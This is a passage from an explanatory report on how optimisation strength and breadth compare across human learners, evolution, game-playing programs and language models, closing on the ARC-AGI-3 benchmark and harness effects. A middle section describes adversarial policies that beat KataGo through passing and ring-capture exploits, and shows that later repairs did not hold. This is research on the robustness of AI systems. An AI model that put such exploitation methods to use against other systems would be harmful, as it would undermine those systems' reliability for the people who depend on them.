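In the original version, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual clues missing, people explored almost at random, and so many gave up that the experimenters raised the payment to encourage players to finish. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since the people who gave up were likely doing worse than those who continued.

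Players took more than twice as long to finish the game when they couldn't use cultural knowledge, such as that a key opens a door. They slowed down even more when they couldn't rely on two very general expectations, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Nobody has to be taught these at school, and they are useful in almost any domain. This fits Yudkowsky's account better than Hanson's. But the players were adults, so the experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned.

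Even in the hardest version, people did far better than the learning program. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, their 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 inputs, and Dubey and colleagues considered the game too large for such a program to solve at all. But the players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. When we measure how quickly a person solves an unfamiliar problem, we are measuring from a starting point that years of experience have already improved.

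### Ten bits per second

A quick human learner may still act and perceive slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2025, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. Their simplest example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average, so with five characters to a word the rate is

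2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

The fingers don't seem to be the main limit. A speaker at a comfortable 160 words a minute reaches only 13 bits per second by the same calculation. People in memory contests can take in information without moving much. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 2^226 orders, so a champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in 226 / 12.74 = 17.7 bits per second.

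Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain uses roughly one in every hundred million of those bits.

Critics object mainly to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He did find the argument convincing for conscious tasks. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

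Zheng and Meister respond to a related objection, that the brain may store far more than people can report, with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw lines whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument is good for simple visual statistics, but it doesn't cover skills such as balance, which involve continual small corrections. The estimate is best read as a limit on deliberate choices. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) takes a similar position, calling the exact figure contested but accepting that the part of human thought that deals with one thing at a time runs at tens of bits per second.

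The estimate doesn't explain why humans are broader than other animals, because nobody has comparable figures for other animals. Zheng and Meister could not find one even for a whole fly. But the limit suggests one reason sharing matters so much. A chess grandmaster considers moves one after another, however large the brain, while a thousand people can pursue a thousand ideas at the same time and tell each other which ones worked.

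### Bits of behaviour and bits of optimisation

The human behavioural rate of 10 bits per second measures something different from the speed of optimisation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person eliminates each second. When someone types, their choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. The calculation needs a rule for which differences matter, but it doesn't need an ordering from worse to better. At this rate, a typist produces 36,000 bits in an hour whether they copy a brilliant proof or an equally predictable false one.

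The two measures can agree in special cases. Suppose a chess player chooses the best of 32 legal moves. If all 32 moves were equally likely, the choice is 5 bits of behaviour, and if the baseline is a random legal move, its strength is also 5 bits. Choosing the worst move would also be 5 bits of behaviour, but its strength would be zero.

A small amount of behaviour can also contribute to a very strong result, depending on the baseline. A doctor who types "penicillin" presses ten keys, which is about 10 bits at the typist's rate. If the baseline is a random choice from a list of 1,024 drugs and only penicillin would cure the patient, the strength is also 10 bits. But if the baseline is a world without medicine, a dose of pure penicillin is astronomically unlikely, so the strength is far greater. Most of it comes from the people who discovered the drug and learned to manufacture it. The doctor's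 speed in bits per second therefore depends on whether the baseline includes accumulated culture.

### One lifetime

At 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits over a hundred years, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister compare this with the human genome, which holds at most about 0.8 gigabytes. A person can therefore take in more information in a lifetime than the genome can hold. These figures don't measure improvement, and much of what people take in is useless or soon forgotten.

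In the wheel experiment, each chain got most of the way to the best design in 25 attempts, while the students' genes stayed the same. The first powered flight in 1903 and the first Moon landing in 1969 were 66 years apart, less than three human generations. Even at the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues' bound allows in their example, a population would gain at most 1,800 bits in three generations, and selection could not direct them towards building rockets.

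Genetic evolution and culture have both helped adults get food from milk. Most adult mammals can't easily digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Genes that let adults digest it spread through some farming populations over thousands of years, because people who could drink milk left more descendants. Making yoghurt or cheese removes much of the lactose, and someone can learn to do that in a few days. Culture also helped cause the genetic change, since the genes had little value until people kept dairy animals.

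### Where human breadth runs out

Evolution prepared humans for some problems and not others, so it is hard to judge a task's difficulty by how it feels. Yudkowsky points out that calculus is objectively much easier than walking, even though nearly every healthy child learns to walk and many adults never learn calculus. Walking requires constant control of a body that is always about to fall, and our brains have inherited machinery for it. Programmers have no inherited machinery for their work, so they keep track of abstract instructions with brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing, and they make many mistakes.

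A large number of separate instincts can't explain calculus or programming, so people must have some more general ability. But that ability works much better on some problems than others. People's general expectations helped them play the video game because it resembled the physical world. In a game without the physical world's regularities, a person would do little better than a program that guesses.

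Some problems may have no regularity that any general reasoner could use. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length. The string is easy to calculate, but if the function is secure, there is no practical way to find a text that produces a given string except by trying one text after another. A random text would match a given 4,096-bit string about once in 2^4,096 tries. A machine that had made a trillion trillion guesses every second since the Big Bang would have made about 2^138 guesses.

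A slip of paper with the right text on it solves the problem at once. Its strength, measured against random texts, is 4,096 bits, more than any person or general reasoning machine could achieve on that problem without seeing the answer. On a second string from the same function, the slip would do no better than chance.

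## Game-playing programs: great strength in one domain

Unlike the slip of paper, a chess program has to find its own answers. The best programs find better moves than any person can, but they can do almost nothing outside the game they were built for. The resources they use are also easy to count, because a program can record every position it examines.

### How the programs choose moves

Deep Blue looked ahead through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line with a weighted sum of features that chess experts had chosen, such as material and king safety. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta search saves much of the work, because once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the others. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by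 Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design in detail for Stockfish, a later champion program, and notes that Deep Blue's was very similar.

This approach failed in Go because nobody could write down good rules for scoring a position. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, instead learned to judge positions. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo learned at first from databases of games, while its successors learned by playing against themselves.

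One of those successors, AlphaZero, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search then looks ahead, mostly along lines that the network rates highly or that the search has not yet explored much. In match play, AlphaZero chooses the move that the search visited most often. From each training game, the network learns to predict the result better and to give each move a probability closer to the one the search arrived at. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training examples.

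AlphaZero's search averages the estimates within each branch, while alpha-beta search relies on the estimate at the end of the best line. If the network badly overrates one position in a thousand, averaging dilutes the mistake, but alpha-beta search may choose a move because of it.

### One win, many baselines

Suppose a program beats a strong opponent in 40 moves, and about one in four legal moves was good enough at each turn. A player choosing moves at random would win this way once in 4^40 games, so the win has a strength of 80 bits. Any competent program scores very high against this baseline, so the score barely distinguishes a good program from a great one. If the baseline is instead an expert as good as the opponent, who would win half the time, the same win has a strength of 1 bit.

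Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their results, make it possible to calculate the cases in between. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points higher expects to score 10/11, which is odds of 10 to 1. A gap of 800 points means odds of 100 to 1. (Silver and colleagues print a version with e in place of 10, which would make 400 points worth only 2.7 to 1. This is probably a misprint.)

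The table shows the strength of one win when the baseline is a weaker player in the program's seat, ignoring draws.

| Baseline player's rating | Baseline player's chance of winning | Strength of the program's win |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the opponent's | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| 400 points lower | 1 in 11 | 3.5 bits |
| 800 points lower | 1 in 101 | 6.7 bits |
| 2,000 points lower | 1 in 100,001 | 16.6 bits |

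Elo ratings also rise with reliability, which barely affects strength. If a program goes from winning 99% of its games to winning 99.9%, its lead over its opponent rises from about 800 points to about 1,200.

But a rating describes a player only in relation to other players. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change any predictions, and a rating of 3,000 in chess isn't comparable to a rating of 3,000 in Go. Silver and colleagues had to anchor their scale to the older programs' published ratings. They also point out that frequent draws between top chess programs compress the scale, so a clearly better program may lead by only a few points.

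### Positions, games and hours

AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, or about 5 million and 4 billion in the one minute allowed per move.

AlphaZero was therefore much more efficient per position, because its network directed the search to the most promising lines. It may not have been more efficient per unit of computation, because evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up Stockfish's features, and the programs ran on different hardware. AlphaZero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, while Stockfish used 64 threads on ordinary processors.

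AlphaZero learned chess in far less time than a person does, but it needed far more games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, or about 1,400 per second. A professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000, about one six-hundredth as many.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaZero, which must have reached a professional's level well before the end of its training, since it overtook Stockfish after about four hours. People also learn from books, teachers and other people's games, while AlphaZero started with only the rules and discovered the most popular human openings. On the other hand, generating its games took 5,000 specialised chips. Stockfish needed no such training, but experts had spent decades refining programs of its kind, and a full account of its efficiency would have to include their work.

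### Nothing but legal moves

A person who wanted to beat Lee Sedol by any means might have telephoned him during the night so that he played badly the next day. AlphaGo could not have found this plan, because it searched only legal Go moves and had no way to represent a telephone or a tired opponent. AlphaZero's chess network gives probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, and every one of them moves a piece on the board. If we rank outcomes by who wins the match, these programs' searches leave out most of the ways to affect the result.

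*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. That fairly describes the training method, which used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that plays chess can't play Go. The method's breadth is also limited, because in all three games two players take turns, both can see the whole board, and the programmers supply exact rules that let the program simulate the consequences of any move.

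### Beaten by a bad player

Even within Go, a strong program can play badly against an unusual opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

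The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, more than it needs to beat the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour.

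By the Elo formula, a win rate of 97.3% would put the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, who cannot beat KataGo in a normal game. No set of ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

People can copy the trick, though the documented cases involve experts. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

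### Repairs that didn't last

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs by training an attacker against each repaired program.

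| Repair | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, version of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. After the nine rounds of repair, one newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Still, the attackers took relatively little computation. The one that won 42% of games needed about a quarter of what had gone into the defender.

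Wu suggested that KataGo's type of network uses a stone's immediate neighbours to determine whether the stone is safe, which could fail on a large ring. But the different type of network failed too, which counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays itself has an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side learns to exploit them.

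### A gap in strength or a lack of breadth?

Ring positions involve the same rules, pieces and knowledge about capturing stones as the rest of Go. KataGo's failure is therefore a gap in strength within one domain, as defined here. This gap hardly affects KataGo's average results because rings are rare in normal games, but an opponent who can choose the position will choose a ring.

The failed repairs suggest that the gap has much in common with a lack of breadth. To a person, it makes little difference how large the ring is or what shape the stones inside it have. Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn to defend against the attack. The programs learned to handle one kind of ring and then lost to the next, as if they had memorised examples without learning the principle. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu likewise put little weight on which variant a particular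 attacker happened to find, since most of the later attacks still used a ring. (One didn't. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.)

A human professional who lost twice to the same trick would start to look out for it, but a fixed copy of KataGo will keep losing to it. People may have similar blind spots, but nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a professional to find them, so it might seem unfair to judge KataGo this way.

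### Where the programs stand in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values this handicap at about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes him as saying before the match that it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game. He had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones.

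Shin won without a bizarre trick. In the second game he followed a known opening sequence for over 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the result was still a surprise, because some analysts had thought a human might need a six-stone handicap. But three games are weak evidence about the size of the gap. If KataGo had a 60% chance of winning each game, Shin would still win the series about 35% of the time. Shin himself said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

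A handicap game may also not show KataGo at its best. Its search normally uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, so it models a weaker player as defending as well as KataGo would. Shin observed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when behind, whereas a human might set traps. Even so, KataGo won the first game after Shin's estimated chance of winning had passed 99%.

General-purpose models can now play chess very well with help from a specialised program. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that contains a neural network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2,697, about the level of a strong grandmaster. Queen can explain its moves in words, but it plays worse than the chess network alone, which is rated 2,987. Without that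 network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

The figure of 514 is very rough, since a player who loses every game could be almost arbitrarily weak. A model that has learned to rely on a chess network may also play worse without it than one that never had it. Queen is small by current standards, so its rating is little guide to how well the largest general models play unaided. Queen does show that a language model can play like a grandmaster while contributing almost none of the chess skill itself.

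## Language models and the training that makes them

Queen relies on a chess network to find its moves, but most language models rely only on what they learned in training. Training and the trained model are two different optimisers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The trained model then works on whatever task someone sets it, usually with its parameters fixed. Training ranks sets of parameters by how well they predict text or earn rewards. For a model that repairs software, outcomes might instead be ranked by how many tests the software passes.

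Hubinger and colleagues count a model as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options and compares them against an explicit objective. It is hard to tell from outside whether a language model does this. This report's definition of an optimiser doesn't require a model to work this way.

A fixed model can improve its results a good deal within one task. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) set GPT-5.4 to work on 18 machine-learning research problems, in areas such as privacy and fairness. In each run the model had 100 steps to improve existing code, and saw the result of each change before proposing the next. The study compared six ways of organising this search. The simplest, which kept a change only if it raised the score, did almost exactly as well on average as the best of the others, an elaborate tree search. The simple method worked best where small changes often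 helped, and stalled where most of them failed. A program that began with the simple method and branched out when progress stopped did better than both. Since the model was the same throughout, its strength on these tasks depended partly on the procedure around it.

### A direction for every parameter

Training starts with random parameters. The model takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program then measures how wrong the prediction was and calculates, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error, and by how much. Using a method called gradient descent, the program changes all the parameters a little in the directions that reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text.

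Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and it multiplies one input by *a*, another by *b*, and adds the results. Both parameters start at 1, the inputs are 2 and 1, and the correct answer is 5. The model's answer is 3, so the squared error is 2² = 4. Calculus shows that raising *a* reduces this error at a rate of 8 per unit, and raising *b* at a rate of 4. If we raise *a* by 0.4 and *b* by 0.2, in proportion to those rates, the answer becomes 2.8 + 1.2 = 4 and the squared error falls to 1.

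Learning from an example takes only about three times as much computation as running the model on it. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), running a model takes about one multiplication per parameter, and finding which way to adjust each parameter takes about two more. Testing a trillion parameters by changing them one at a time would require running the model a trillion times.

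Natural selection has nothing like this, because an animal's early death doesn't show which gene was at fault. Random changes are also much less effective than calculated ones. In a model with n parameters, a small random change typically alters the error by about 1/√n as much as the best change of the same size, or a millionth as much if the model has a trillion parameters. It is also as likely to increase the error as to reduce it.

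Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with each parameter, and it makes only small changes at each step. It can't add a new layer to a network, so engineers have to choose the structure beforehand. Selection, by contrast, can work with any inherited difference, including the accidental duplication of a whole gene.

### Bits per word and bits per attempt

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token in a text, and the actual token is the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as maths problems, and an automatic checker marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Training then makes everything the model did in successful attempts more likely and everything it did in failed ones less likely.

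An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast compares how much the model can learn each time. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, seeing that token provides log₂(1/p) bits. If it has a chance p of succeeding at a task, hearing whether it succeeded provides, on average, at most

p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂[1/(1 − p)]

bits. The table applies both formulas to a one-token answer.

| Chance that the model is right | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from hearing "right" or "wrong" |
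|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

The last row seems to favour reinforcement learning only because the right-hand column averages in the rare surprise of being wrong, while the middle column leaves that case out. Being told "right" or "wrong" can't be more informative on average than seeing the right answer, because anyone who sees the answer can also work out whether a guess matched it.

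Reinforcement learning teaches a model almost nothing if the model almost never succeeds, which is why it works much better after pre-training. Self-play solves this problem for game programs because an opponent of equal skill keeps the chance of winning near one half.

Reinforcement learning of this kind still adjusts every parameter. But the model's output fixes the direction of each adjustment. The result of the attempt supplies one number, which determines only whether to go forwards or backwards along that direction, and how far. That number is the only information about the task that training gets from the attempt.

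Thinking Machines Lab tested a consequence of this with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The lab trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that makes about 320,000 bits. Training 3 million extra parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. But on large collections of text, small sets of extra parameters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

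The experiment is consistent with the estimate of one bit per attempt but can't confirm it. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the 3 million parameters could hold about 6 million bits, or 19 bits per attempt. They would probably have sufficed even if the model had learned ten bits from each attempt.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model with strong reasoning, shows how little information may be enough. Its reinforcement learning had 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question:

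10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5.3 million attempts, or at most about 5.3 million bits

These 5.3 million bits amount to less than 0.7 megabytes. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that pre-training offers about 3 bits per token. At that rate, about 1.8 million tokens of text, roughly a dozen novels, would provide the same number of bits.

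Reinforcement learning gives the model even less information per token when tasks are longer. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than Ord's figure for pre-training. If it takes a million tokens, the maximum is 3 million times less.

Ord checks his figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. He counts about 30 bits of storage per parameter, which gives 3 bits per training token. But if a parameter can hold only about 2 bits of knowledge, GPT-4 stored about 0.2 bits per token. That would reduce the factor of 30,000 to about 2,000, which is still very large.

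Ord points out that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more valuable than others. For example, whether a proof is correct matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Developers could also get more than one bit per attempt by awarding partial credit, or by training a model to predict its surroundings as well as its rewards.

Bits of feedback are also different from bits of strength. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning and half the time afterwards. Measured against the model before reinforcement learning, each success is a 10-bit result. The feedback didn't have to supply the whole solution, because the model could already produce it occasionally.

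Ord guesses that the low rate of information reduces breadth more than strength. Pre-training on all kinds of text improved models on subjects nobody had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, whereas reinforcement learning improves them on the tasks that developers choose. Training a program on one Atari game usually interfered with its learning another, though DeepMind had hoped it would help. If Ord is right, later models should do very well on targeted tests and gain less on unfamiliar problems. Results from 2026 are relevant to this prediction but inconclusive.

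### What a child hears and what a model reads

By one estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the early teens. That estimate is the basis for the word limit in BabyLM, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion tokens is about 7.5 trillion words, or 75,000 times the 100 million in the estimate.

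The child therefore learns far faster than the model per word but far more slowly per day, because a 100-day training run on 10 trillion tokens would process more than a million tokens a second.

The comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in. Children see and touch the things people talk about, and can ask questions. But blind children learn to speak well too, so vision can't explain most of the difference. Children also start with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a model starts with random numbers.

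Much of the model's training text goes towards teaching it about a wide range of subjects. In BabyLM's first round in 2023, the winning entries did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those small models could handle sentences, but they couldn't have learned particle physics or ancient Greek philosophy from text that barely mentioned them. A thirteen-year-old doesn't know much about these subjects either. Comparing total word counts therefore exaggerates the child's advantage at learning any one thing, though nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

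### Evolution or a lifetime?

People often compare training to evolution when they argue about what training will produce. Hubinger and colleagues didn't expect their own version of the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, but others have drawn firmer conclusions from the analogy. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work across many domains, as human abilities once did, but the methods used to keep it safe do not.

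Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied in 2023 with the essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argued that evolution adjusts genes, which determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Nearly all of a person's skills come from learning, which changes the brain enormously in the time evolution takes to complete one generation. For most of history, nearly everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. Human abilities grew suddenly once people could pass on what they learned, because the results of this much faster process could then accumulate. Training a model already keeps its results, because gradient descent changes the parameters directly and engineers save them. Pope therefore compared training to learning within a lifetime, and saw no reason to expect a similar jump from it.

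The size of the genome supports part of this. The genome holds about 6 billion bits (0.8 gigabytes), and a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is one bit for every 16,000 connections, so genes can't specify each connection, whereas training sets every parameter of a model.

Pope made exceptions for AI systems that speed up AI research and systems that search for useful training data. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that exceptions like these were enough to cause the jump. The researcher Andrej Karpathy objects to the comparison with a lifetime for a different reason, calling pre-training a "crappy evolution" because it has to build the starting point that a newborn inherits.

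| | Evolution | One lifetime | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in a brain | Parameters |
| Starting point | Earlier genes | A brain built partly by genes | Random numbers |
| Feedback | Number of offspring | Constant, from the senses and from rewards | Every token, or the result of each attempt |
| What lasts | Genes | Whatever other people learn | All the parameters |

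Whether training is better compared to evolution or to learning within a lifetime depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Pre-training resembles lifetime learning in how often feedback arrives, but evolution in where it starts. Reinforcement learning on very long tasks gets feedback almost as rarely as evolution does.

Pope's argument also leaves out a fast process in language models whose results mostly disappear. While working on a task, a model can discover new facts and use them in its later reasoning, but that reasoning is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. A benchmark of unfamiliar games has since made it possible to measure how much difference saving the reasoning makes.

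### What ARC-AGI-3 asks

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that test the kind of efficient learning that Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, uses to define intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or select a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win.

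The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so the games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a practical test of whether two problems belong to the same domain.

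Except on the easy opening levels, a player who moves at random should clear a level less than once in 10,000 tries. Clearing one of these harder levels therefore counts as at least 13 bits of optimisation relative to random play.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model took)²

The maximum is 115% according to the text, though the formula as printed would allow 132%. The baseline is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15, level 2 has 2/15, and so on up to 5/15.

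Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. A model takes 10 actions on the first level, 20 on the second and 40 on the third, and fails the fourth. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11%

A model that completed all five levels in 20 actions each would get 25%. The score combines strength with efficiency, so a low score can mean that the model failed or that it used many actions.

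The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players, but the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the players' records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

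### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The best model at the release in March 2026 scored almost nothing. By September one had nearly a perfect score.

| When | Model | Setup | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official leaderboard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
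| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own memory features | 99.9% |

A model would score 0.50% if it cleared the opening level at human speed in one game out of 13 and failed everything else. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both figures for Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected the outlet's own coverage, explains that Astra's like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

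A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It lets a model write notes for itself but doesn't show it its private reasoning from earlier moves. OpenAI found that this seriously handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again before every action. The harness also deletes the oldest messages when the record grows too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the model's score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

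OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that official scores use one standard setup so that comparisons are fair. But ARC Prize then got a similar result in its own tests of Astra, and it now publishes both kinds of score.

Those tests also varied how much reasoning Astra did. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but was at least 96.7% at every setting with OpenAI's memory features, even with reasoning turned off. In the standard harness, Astra mostly lacked a good record of what it had already worked out. Oddly, it did better there with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, but Astra may have done its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

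### Where the breadth is

Astra had the same parameters in both harnesses, so they alone can't explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. One could conclude that breadth belongs to the whole system and that it makes no sense to ask how broad the model is by itself. Similarly, few people could do long calculations without paper.

But some additions supply more of the answer than others. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers hadn't seen. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The harness seems to have contained strategies that suited only some games. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, which makes it useless on new games.

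OpenAI's memory features, which ChatGPT also uses for ordinary conversations, contain nothing about the games. The most natural reading is therefore that Astra's parameters already held most of the breadth, and that the model needed to remember its own discoveries to use it. This also partly supports Pope's critics, because keeping the results of a fast process did produce a sudden improvement. But this learning lasted for one game, and nothing Astra discovered changed its parameters.

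ARC Prize still has a reason to report the lower score. The standard harness provides all the information needed to win, and a model that was better at choosing what to write down would lose less of that information between moves.

With its memory features and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient for longer. People were still cheaper, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each game they completed.

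### How unfamiliar were the games?

High scores on a new test are evidence of breadth only if training hasn't already covered the test. Chollet and his colleagues believe that training had covered the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one prompt, they gave Google's Gemini 3 a grid of numbers without saying what the numbers stood for, and in its reasoning the model matched them to the colours that ARC puzzles use. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on them. A model might then do well on the private puzzles because it has practised on something close to each of them.

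ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 private ones are more difficult and mostly use different rules. But anyone can see the format, and a developer could invent thousands of similar games to train a model on. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of this training a developer did. If OpenAI did none, Astra's result is strong evidence against Ord's prediction that recent training narrows what models can do, but if it did a great deal, the result is roughly what he would expect.

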